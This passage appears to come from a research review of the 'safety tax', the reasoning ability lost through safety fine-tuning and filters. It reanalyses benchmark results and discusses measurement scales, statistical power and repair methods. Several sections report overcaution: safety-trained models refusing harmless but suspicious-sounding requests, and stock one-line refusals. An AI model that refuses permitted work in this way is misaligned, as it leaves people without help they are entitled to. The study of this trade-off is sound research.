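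For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues criticised the practice of presenting process-based feedback and better mathematics scores as research on supervising advanced AI.

This objection considerably weakens the claim of a negative alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues measured correct answers. They argued that process supervision would also make reasoning safer and easier to interpret, but they did not test this, so their experiment is better evidence that process supervision improves performance than that it improves alignment. They also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, and did not use the feedback to train the model that wrote them.

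Yet correlations across different models cannot show that a particular method fails to make a particular model safer. Ren and colleagues themselves note that one measure of how well a model judges its own uncertainty mostly tracks accuracy across models, but can isolate that judgment when researchers compare methods on a single model. Process supervision may still have a negative cost, but that would be little evidence about refusals, filters or shutdown, which prevent harm by stopping a system from doing something it could otherwise do. A developer who wants to show that one of these has a negative cost would need a paired comparison and a safety measure that does not simply rise with capability.

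### Subject matter instead of difficulty

The idea that the cost depends on a task's subject rather than its difficulty comes less from published arguments than from where developers aim their constraints. OpenAI's classifiers, for example, target cyberattacks and biological weapons. They can also affect legitimate work, because a request to find a weakness in a company's network looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the company's own security team.

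This problem grows as models improve. Ren and colleagues tested models' knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and found correlations of 81% to 88% with general capability. A model that is better at helping a vaccine researcher is therefore likely to know more that could help an attacker, so its developer has more reason to restrict both kinds of help.

The subject-matter claim makes different predictions from the view that cost grows with difficulty:

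| Task | If cost grows with difficulty | If cost follows subject |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mathematics | Low | Low |
| Hard mathematics | High | Low |
| Easy biology that resembles misuse | Low | High |
| Hard biology that resembles misuse | High | High |

When a benchmark mixes subjects, a cost that depends on subject can easily look like one that depends on difficulty. Suppose a filter blocks half of all biology requests, easy or hard, and nothing else. If biology makes up 4% of a benchmark's easy tasks and 40% of its hard ones, the filter blocks 2% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. A researcher who sorted the tasks only by difficulty would find ten times as much blocking on the hard ones, even though the filter blocks easy and hard biology requests at the same rate. Testing hard mathematics and easy biology separately would show whether the cost follows difficulty or subject.

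The claim is most plausible for refusals and filters. It does not explain the losses that Lin and colleagues found in translation and reading comprehension, which have no special connection with harm. Training that changes a model's weights can damage abilities unrelated to its target. The claim also does not apply to a rule that an agent must ask permission before each purchase, because the rule would interrupt every purchase, whether or not it had any connection with harm.

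Some filters flag unusual requests, whatever their subject. Bai and colleagues tested one that uses few or no examples of harmful requests. It measures how far a model's internal activity on a request lies from its activity on ordinary, helpful conversations, so it might block an unusual question in pure mathematics. If harder questions tend to be more unusual, such a filter would block more harmless questions as difficulty increased, in every subject.

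A filter aimed at one subject may still affect hard tasks in that subject more than easy ones. Developers have much more reason to block advanced laboratory methods that few people know than biology taught in school. Such a filter would reduce performance more on harder biology tasks and have almost no effect on mathematics. Researchers can test for this by rating tasks separately for difficulty and resemblance to misuse, then comparing easy and hard tasks that resemble misuse equally.

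## Does the answer depend on how the loss is measured?

The same scores can suggest that a constraint hurts hard tasks most or easy tasks most, depending on the scale used to express the loss. This is true of the scores in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which come from testing one model on three benchmarks of different difficulty, before and after safety training.

### Safety training on a reasoning model

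The paper introducing SafeChain, a dataset of reasoned refusals, reported that training on the dataset made reasoning models safer and raised some of their reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues checked this on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Its developers had made it by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1 separately on two datasets, making five passes through 1,000 safety examples each time. In the SafeChain examples, the model reasons at length about a harmful request before refusing it. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. They tested each model on 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. The harmfulness score is the percentage of answers that a separate classifier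 judged harmful.

The reasoning tests used three benchmarks. AIME24 has 30 problems from a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, MATH500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty from the MATH benchmark, and GPQA has 198 multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. The table gives all scores as percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
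| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but after ten minutes of training on eight processors, the model scored lower on all three benchmarks than Qwen had before it was trained to reason. The examples may have taught the model to shorten its reasoning on every question, harmful or not. SafeChain lowered scores much less, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the original Qwen.

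Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models made from Qwen. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points without making the model safer (its harmfulness score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5), which suggests that part of the loss in such experiments comes from further fine-tuning of any kind. Huang and colleagues used only fine-tuning on example answers, and they warned that reinforcement learning might give different results.

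### Four scales for one loss

Researchers usually report the loss as a difference in scores. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model. But there are other reasonable ways to compare a success rate without the constraint, s₀, with the rate with it, s₁. Here are four of them, applied to the SafeChain results:

| Measure | Formula | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 |
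|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | s₀ − s₁ | 10.0 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Share of successes lost | (s₀ − s₁) ÷ s₀ | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| Growth in failures | (s₀ − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₀) | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Loss in log-odds | ln[s₀ ÷ (1 − s₀)] − ln[s₁ ÷ (1 − s₁)] | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a score of 40% gives odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. SafeChain training cut the odds of success by about 36% on both AIME24 and MATH500.

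For both Qwen and s1.1, AIME24 is the hardest of the three sets and MATH500 is the easiest. The loss grew with difficulty when measured in points or as a share of successes. But the model's failures grew proportionally more on the easiest set, rising by half on MATH500 and by only about a sixth on AIME24. In log-odds, the loss was almost the same on the hardest and easiest sets.

The ranking changes again with DirectRefusal. Scores fell by 42.8 points on MATH500 but only 26.7 on AIME24. Failures on MATH500 rose to six times their former number, and its loss in log-odds was also the largest, at 2.44 against 1.47 for AIME24. AIME24 came out worst on only one of the four measures, the share of successes lost, at 67% against 47% for MATH500.

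Such disagreements are hard to avoid. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. Harder tasks have lower success rates by definition, so a constraint that also lowers success cannot lower the success rate by both the same number of percentage points and the same proportion at every level of difficulty.

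Changing the scale can reverse which of two drops in score is larger, unless the range covered by one drop lies inside the range covered by the other. SafeChain lowered the AIME24 score from 40 to 30 and the MATH500 score from 91.6 to 87.4. Those ranges don't overlap, so a scale that stretches one part of the range from 0 to 100 and squeezes another could make either drop the larger one. When both sets start from the same score, the bigger drop always contains the smaller, so all scales agree on which is larger.

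The right scale depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that pays for finished tasks should count percentage points, which measure how many tasks it loses per hundred attempted. A researcher who uses a model only for problems at the edge of its ability may care more about the share of successes lost. For someone running a system that must rarely fail, a rise in failures from 8.4% to 12.6% may matter more than any change on AIME24.

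Log-odds are a suitable measure for testing whether a constraint interferes more with difficult reasoning. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, separates "conceptual" interactions, in which one factor changes the influence of another, from "mechanical" ones, which arise because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. If a constraint lowers the log-odds of success by 0.44 on every task, a task with a 50% success rate loses 10.8 percentage points, while a task at 99% loses 0.5 and a task at 1% loses 0.4. These differences are mechanical, because the loss in log-odds is the same for every task. Simonsohn recommends the log-odds coefficient for basic questions about how factors influence each other, and the change in probability for practical questions about outcomes.

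### Floors, ceilings and guessing

A model cannot lose more points on a test set than it started with. It started with 40 on AIME24 and 91.6 on MATH500, which helps explain why the most destructive training lowered its score by more points on MATH500, the easier set. The same limit applies to c(d), the capability lost at difficulty d. On tasks so hard that the model fails even without the constraint, c(d) must be close to zero. The claim that the loss grows with difficulty therefore cannot hold across all difficulties if the loss is measured in points. It must be restricted to a limited range of difficulty or use a different scale.

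A benchmark can also hide losses if it is too easy, because a model can lose some ability and still answer nearly every question. Such benchmarks are common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks which found that the leading models' scores were tightly bunched on 29 of them, often near the top of the scale. A constraint that appears to have no effect on an easy benchmark may substantially reduce performance on harder work.

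Random guessing scores higher on multiple-choice questions. GPQA offers four options, so random answers score about 25%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 (*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, 2025), so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. We can correct for guessing on GPQA by assuming that the model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, which gives a score of k + (1 − k) ÷ 4.

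By this formula, s1.1 solved 44.8% of the questions without guessing before SafeChain training and 35.4% after. The correction raises the share of successes lost from 12% to 21%, close to the 25% for AIME24, and the loss in log-odds from 0.29 to 0.39. The log-odds losses on the three benchmarks are then 0.44, 0.39 and 0.45, as if the training had made every problem harder by roughly the same amount. The correction is crude, because a model that can rule out two options will guess better than chance.

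### The price of regaining the old score

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike prefers to measure the tax by how much more computing, as a percentage, a constrained model needs to recover the lost score each time someone uses it. One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and some procedure picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 does twice the work, so its tax is 100%.

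The tax in Leike's next example should be 30%, not 40%. The model needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, and Leike multiplies 4 by 10% to get the tax. But the other 90% of tasks still take one answer each, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computing.

This measure is easy to convert into money, but the amount depends on how quickly scores rise with computing. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), scores can rise in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used if the method of picking answers is good. Each doubling of computing then adds the same number of points. Regaining 10 points takes four times the computing (a tax of 300%) if a doubling adds 5 points, but 32 times (a tax of 3,100%) if it adds only 2.

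Results for s1-32B, the predecessor of s1.1, suggest that the points lost on MATH500 might take the most extra computation to regain. *s1* (2025) reports that making the model continue working when it would otherwise have stopped raised its score from 50.0 to 56.7 on AIME24, from 56.6 to 59.6 on GPQA, and from 92.6 to 93.0 on MATH500. These gains equal about two-thirds of the points s1.1 lost to SafeChain on AIME24, but only a tenth of those it lost on MATH500.

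An idealised calculation gives the opposite ranking. It assumes that every problem in a set is equally hard, that attempts are independent, and that a checker always recognises a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Regaining the old score would then take 43% more attempts on AIME24 and 20% more on MATH500. Real sets include problems that a model almost always gets wrong, and repeated attempts help very little on those. Leike's measure also has no finite value for some constraints, such as a filter that always blocks a request, because no amount of computing will get an answer past it.

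### An experiment that could test for growth with difficulty

A sound test starts with a paired comparison of the model with the constraint on and off, using the same instructions and the same limit on the length of the working. For safety training, researchers should also fine-tune a copy of the model for just as long on harmless examples, to separate the effect of the safety data from the effect of further training.

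*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes several checks that would be useful here. Researchers can compare two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no effect, and then test a change already known to have an effect. They can also decide in advance the largest difference they will treat as no difference. Without such a limit, a small study that finds nothing can be mistaken for evidence that a constraint doesn't reduce performance.

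Next, researchers can rate each task's difficulty from other systems' successes and failures. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses a standard method from educational testing, the Rasch model, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a record of which agents solved which tasks. The estimated difficulty also reflects anything else that makes agents fail, such as strict marking or a task that nobody could complete, so researchers should inspect the tasks rated hardest.

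They can then fit the results of the paired comparison with a logistic model, which describes how the log-odds of success depend on the task and the constraint. For a task with difficulty d, where d is zero for an average task, the model is:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a − b·d − g·C − h·C·d + u

- p is the probability of success.
- C is 1 with the constraint on and 0 with it off.
- a is the log-odds of success on an average task without the constraint.
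- b is how much the log-odds fall for each unit of difficulty.
- g is the constraint's cost, in log-odds, on a task of average difficulty.
- h is the change in that cost for each additional unit of difficulty.
- u is the task's own deviation from the general pattern. It is the same with the constraint on and off, which preserves the pairing.

The answer depends on h. If h is above zero, the constraint interferes more with harder tasks. If h is zero, it acts like a fixed increase in difficulty, and if h is below zero, it affects easy tasks more.

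For example, let a = 0, b = 1, g = 0.4, h = 0.2 and u = 0. On an easy task with d = −2, the model succeeds 88% of the time with or without the constraint. On an average task with d = 0, the constraint lowers its success rate from 50% to 40%. On a hard task with d = 2, the rate falls from 12% to 6%. The loss in log-odds rises from 0 to 0.4 to 0.8, but the loss in percentage points is largest on the average task. A researcher who looked only at percentage points could miss the increase with difficulty that h measures.

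The formula needs to account for guessing when a model can guess the answer. With four options, a success probability of p becomes 0.25 + 0.75p. Researchers also need to check whether hard tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than easy tasks do. If they do, a constraint that slightly lowers a model's general ability will have a larger effect on hard tasks, even if it has no effect specific to them.

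*CurveShift* (2026) deals with this problem while studying a related question, whether newer agents have improved more on hard tasks than their general progress would suggest. It estimates each agent's ability without using the hard tasks, so an unusual result on those tasks cannot alter the estimate. It also fixes in advance how sharply hard tasks separate stronger agents from weaker ones. A study of constraints could similarly estimate the constrained model's ability from easy and medium tasks, then test whether the model does worse than predicted on the hard ones.

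### How many tasks the test needs

The fall from 40% to 30% on AIME24 is a drop from 12 correct answers to 9. All the scores Huang and colleagues report for s1.1 correspond to whole numbers of problems, as they would if the model attempted each problem once. Scores from single attempts at small sets are unstable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs of each of nine models, which differed only in the random numbers used to generate answers. The standard deviation across runs was between 5 and 15 points, and the instability was worst on AIME24 and another small set.

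If the two runs of s1.1 are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the SafeChain loss runs from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 34 on AIME24, from a gain of 3 to a loss of 17 on GPQA, and from a loss of 0.4 to a loss of 8 on MATH500. Only the MATH500 loss, the smallest of the three, can be distinguished from no loss. DirectRefusal clearly reduced performance on every set. Its loss was 16 points larger on MATH500 than on AIME24, but the margin of error is 22 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

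A standard formula gives the number of tasks that a study needs. Suppose that researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a loss when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With separate sets of tasks for the constrained and unconstrained model, each set must contain about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₀(1 − s₀) + s₁(1 − s₁)] ÷ (s₀ − s₁)²

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a fall from 40% to 30%, this is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 tasks in each arm.

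Past exams could supply that many AIME problems, since *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* used 933 from 1983 to 2024. But models' training data may include old problems and their solutions, and a score based on memorized answers doesn't measure how well a model solves hard problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 40% on the old problems and only 1% on the 30 from 2025.

Pairing, which means testing both versions on the same tasks, reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose the constraint turns 15% of tasks from successes into failures, while chance turns 5% from failures into successes. The average loss is still 10 points, but about 150 paired tasks are enough to detect it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends several attempts per question. In one of its examples, with 198 questions, making ten attempts at each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable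 difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, which is still about the size of the SafeChain loss on GPQA.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a larger benefit from pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. Two typical models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

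Extra attempts at each problem cannot make up for having very few problems. If the true loss varied between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, even unlimited attempts at 30 problems would barely be enough to reliably detect an average loss of 10 points. Wang argues that very hard benchmarks also need enough problems, even if nobody could pass them by luck. One solution to a famous open problem is impressive without any statistics, but once models have some successes on a benchmark, the usual statistical rules apply. Wang adds that noisy answers make Rasch-style difficulty ratings unreliable, which is another reason for repeated attempts.

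*EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks that found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Showing that the loss is larger on hard tasks than on easy ones takes far more data than showing that there is a loss. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains why. In a balanced experiment, the difference between two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. If that difference is also half as large as the average effect, a study needs 16 times the sample to detect it with the same reliability. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting the difference.

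Suppose a constraint lowers success from 40% to 30% on hard tasks and from 90% to 85% on easy ones. The loss is 5 percentage points larger on hard tasks, but in log-odds the losses are nearly equal, at 0.44 for hard tasks and 0.46 for easy ones. An unpaired study would need about 2,100 hard tasks and 2,100 easy ones in each arm to detect the 5-point difference. Pairing and repeated attempts could reduce that to about 230 tasks of each kind if they cut the standard error to a third, roughly what Wang achieved on HumanEval.

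## Does safety training harm hard reasoning most?

Since *Safety Tax*, several research teams have run similar experiments with other models, safety datasets and training methods. None tested enough hard problems to detect a modest difference in how much safety training harms performance on hard and easy tasks. Their results can still show whether a large difference appears whenever safety training works.

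If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, safety training should harm hard reasoning most. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests would lose more on competition mathematics than on school arithmetic, and restoring its scores would also weaken its refusals. If faulty training causes the loss, its size should depend mainly on the dataset and method, and better training should remove it on hard problems without making the model less safe. If the loss depends on subject matter, mathematics scores should fall by almost nothing at any level of difficulty.

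### Losses from easy to hard

The easiest benchmark in these studies is GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. MATH500, GPQA and AIME24 follow in rough order of difficulty, and some studies add AIME25, the 30 problems from the 2025 exam. But some recent reasoning models do as well on MATH500 as on GSM8K, and one of the models below does better on AIME24 than on GPQA.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, fine-tuned two reasoning models on three sets of safety examples. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples, and R2D-R1 is also large. STAR-1 has about 1,000, which its makers based on written safety policies and filtered strictly. The table gives reasoning scores as percentages and, in the last column, safety scores from 0 to 1 on AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke harmful answers.

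| Model | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME24 | AIME25 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.0 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 30.5 | 0.37 |
| after R2D-R1 | 86.8 | 46.5 | 39.6 | 29.4 | 0.56 |
| after SafeChain | 91.1 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 28.6 | 0.37 |
| after STAR-1 | 91.8 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 31.9 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.4 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 40.6 | 0.73 |
| after R2D-R1 | 91.7 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 36.0 | 0.75 |
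| after SafeChain | 95.0 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 39.1 | 0.49 |
| after STAR-1 | 95.5 | 59.8 | 74.7 | 42.6 | 0.78 |

Safety training with R2D-R1 or SafeChain lowered both models' scores most on AIME24. In every case, scores fell less on AIME25, which is harder for both models, so the losses did not consistently grow with difficulty. Some of the AIME24 loss may come from forgetting memorised solutions, because its problems had been public for longer.

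R2D-R1 and SafeChain reduced reasoning performance more overall than STAR-1 and did less for safety. STAR-1 produced the safest models in the table and lowered no benchmark score by 2 points or more. SafeChain left one model no safer and made the other considerably less safe, so its reasoning losses can't be attributed to effective safety training.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues found much larger losses. They worked mainly with s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*, and trained it with five passes through about 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. DirectRefusal is the set of one-sentence refusals from *Safety Tax*. In R1-ACT, the model restates the request, judges whether it is harmful and then decides how to respond. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.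 The last column shows the average percentage of safe answers on three tests.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Average | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 39.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| after DirectRefusal | 26.6 | 10.2 | 25.8 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| after STAR-1 | 66.3 | 54.3 | 31.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| after R1-ACT | 35.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 |

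On the 32-billion-parameter version, DirectRefusal lowered scores from 94.1 to 58.1 on GSM8K, from 92.6 to 74.4 on MATH500, from 60.1 to 35.4 on GPQA and from 26.7 to 20.0 on AIME24. The score fell most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, while the drop on AIME24 amounted to only two problems.

The scoring makes these figures hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues cut off each answer at 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Jia and colleagues allowed about 32,000. The 5,000-token limit probably lowered scores most on AIME24, where solutions are long, so safety training had less room to lower them further. In *Safety Tax*, the same 32-billion-weight model scored 40.0 on AIME24 before any safety training. The format of answers may also have affected scores. Xie and colleagues reported a score of 19.2% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, but it scored 74.8% on the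 full MATH benchmark in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. A score of 4.3% on MMLU-Pro is worse than random guessing, so some wrong answers were presumably unfinished or unreadable to the scoring program.

The null-space paper also tested older safety methods on two chat models that do not write out long reasoning. SafeRLHF trains a model to be helpful while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. W-DOOR trains on safety and general data together. The hardest mathematics test was OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

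| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.7 | 74.8 | 37.8 |
| after SafeRLHF | 75.3 | 44.6 | 22.2 |
| after W-DOOR | 57.9 | 37.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 75.4 | 27.6 | 5.7 |
| after SafeRLHF | 51.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |

SafeRLHF lowered Qwen's score by 6 points on GSM8K and 30 on MATH. It also made the model less safe, raising the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench benchmark from 14% to 32%. W-DOOR cut that rate to 0.5%, so its score losses are better evidence of how an effective safety constraint affects reasoning.

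Converting the larger losses to log-odds allows a fairer comparison between benchmarks with different starting scores. The GPQA figures include the correction for guessing.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH or MATH500 | GPQA | AIME24 | AIME25 or OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D-R1, DeepSeek 7B | – | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| SafeChain, DeepSeek 7B | – | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| R2D-R1, Qwen3-8B | – | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
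| SafeChain, Qwen3-8B | – | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | 2.44 | 1.46 | 1.70 | 0.38 | – |
| W-DOOR, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.18 | 1.61 | – | – | 1.22 |
| SafeRLHF, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 1.30 | – | – | 0.75 |
| SafeRLHF, Llama3-8B | 1.05 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.57 |

The loss does not rise steadily with difficulty in any row. It was clearly larger on the hardest set than on the easiest only for SafeRLHF on Qwen, and the same method showed the opposite pattern on Llama. Each AIME column covers only 30 problems, so a moderate extra loss on hard problems is still possible, but these results make it unlikely that a large one generally accompanies safety training.

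Safety training can also lower scores outside mathematics. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, plain fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GPQA score unchanged at 34.2. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, fell from 64.3 to 57.3, and its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 3.3 to 0.8. SimpleQA was by far the hardest of the three by success rate, and the model lost about three-quarters of its correct answers on it. However, SimpleQA tests recall rather than reasoning, and a model trained on refusals may decline to answer its questions.

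### How safety examples damage reasoning

Researchers have proposed three causes, which can operate together. One is that the training examples don't read like the model's own writing. Fine-tuning raises the probability, p, that the model gives to each next word in an example, and the push on that word's score is proportional to 1 − p. A word with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets about ten times the push of a word with a probability of 0.9 (0.99 versus 0.1). An example from another model contains many unlikely words, including turns of phrase that have nothing to do with safety, so training on it changes how the model writes and reasons in general as well as how it responds to harmful requests.

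Xie and colleagues tested this with DirectRefusal. As they increased the number of examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to MATH500 became less like its original ones, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. This correlation is weak evidence, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different answer. They also had the model rewrite the examples in its own words. With 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were.

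That experiment is more convincing, but rewriting a one-sentence thought may also make it longer, so the rewriting could be correcting a different cause of damage, which is that the reasoning is too short. DirectRefusal teaches the model to write one sentence of reasoning and stop. All of its examples are harmful requests, so none of them teach the model to keep thinking about a mathematics problem. If the model learns to stop early on other problems too, its performance should fall most on those that need long reasoning.

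Two results suggest this habit matters. Rewriting raised average accuracy by 30 points for DirectRefusal but by only 3 for STAR-1, whose examples already reason at length. After training on DirectRefusal, the model also complied with only about half of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in a test called XSTest, and it often repeated the stock sentence. But the habit can't fully explain the pattern of losses, because DirectRefusal also ruined performance on grade-school problems that need little working.

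Jia and colleagues looked for a subtler narrowing of the model's reasoning by measuring how evenly it spread probability over possible next words at points of hesitation, such as "wait" or "alternatively". A higher figure means that the model has more likely ways to continue. On AIME24, this figure fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after fine-tuning on STAR-1, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They connected the drop to worse reasoning, but the model fine-tuned on STAR-1 solved slightly more AIME24 problems than before, so this amount of narrowing evidently did no harm there.

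The last proposed cause is that safety training overwrites weights that other skills use. For each skill, researchers can calculate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. If gₛ is the safety gradient, gᵣ is the reasoning gradient and η is the step size, a small safety update changes the reasoning error by about −η⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩. When the two gradients conflict, their inner product ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ is negative, so the safety update makes reasoning worse. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* presents this interference as one source of the loss, alongside poor data, badly calibrated refusals and training settings.

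Training settings may explain why training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's scores by 17 points on average but hardly affected Jia and colleagues' models. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, so each update changed the weights much more. The number of updates also matters. Jia and colleagues processed 256 examples per update, so five passes through STAR-1 took about 20 updates, while one pass through SafeChain took more than 150. They limited the larger datasets to one pass because longer training substantially damaged reasoning.

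Overwriting isn't necessarily related to difficulty, but small errors add up over a long solution. Suppose that safety training lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. If the model never corrects a mistake, its success rate falls from 95% to 90% on a five-step problem, and from 61% to 36% on a 50-step problem. Reasoning models often notice and correct mistakes, which would reduce this effect. The small losses on AIME25 suggest that the effect was not large in those experiments.

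### What the repairs recover

Xie and colleagues' fix, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), turns their rewriting experiment into a training method. The model rewrites the reasoning and final answer of each safety example in its own words. A program restores the original text when a rewrite runs too long or comments on the task. The model is then fine-tuned on the resulting examples in the ordinary way. The table gives the share of the DirectRefusal loss that DGR recovered.

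| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 82% | 78% | 86% | – |
| s1.1-32B | 84% | 58% | 47% | 0% |

The larger model's results are the best sign in these studies that damage is harder to repair on hard problems, though the AIME24 loss was only two problems. DGR also slightly lowered the 32-billion-weight model's average share of safe answers, from 97.0% to 93.9%.

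DGR did better when combined with QLoRA, a gentler form of training that keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of additional ones. With rewritten examples, s1.1-7B gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and scored 82.9 on GSM8K, 80.8 on MATH500 and 44.9 on GPQA, about the same as before or better. With the original examples, QLoRA preserved the model's reasoning but did not make it safer. Xie and colleagues report these results only for the smaller model and without AIME.

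Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that even training examples in the model's own words can do unnecessary damage. They compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without an instruction to be safe. The difference was largest in the first ten tokens of the response, where the model begins to comply or refuse, and faded after about 30. Ordinary fine-tuning nevertheless trains the model on every token of the example.

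Their method, OPSA, uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student answers a request without any special instruction. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, receives the same request and the student's answer so far, plus an instruction to refuse harmful requests or help with harmless ones. Training moves the student's probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. The student's weights barely change where the two already agree. The researchers tried 30 refusal instructions and kept the one that most often turned the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones.

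Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with SafeChain and ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of refusals that the model itself wrote. The table shows scores averaged over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 87.6 | 40.3 |
| SafeChain | 83.1 | 81.7 | 35.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 84.2 | 82.4 | 35.6 |
| OPSA | 85.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |

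OPSA recovered almost all the lost performance on GPQA, the hardest of the three tests, and less on the easier mathematics. Its models were also safer overall than ThinkSafe's. Part of the GPQA gain may come from giving valid answers more often. After SafeChain training, the smallest model scored 17.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. On average, OPSA's models refused about 11% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, up from less than 1% before training.

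Other repairs block damaging updates directly. Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO) starts from the fact that each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. The researchers ran 1,000 ordinary questions through the model and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix, K. They then allowed only safety updates Δ for which ΔK = 0, so that

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK.

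The layer's output stays the same on those inputs but can change on others. In practice, ΔK is only approximately zero because the researchers also allow updates along directions that ordinary questions hardly use.

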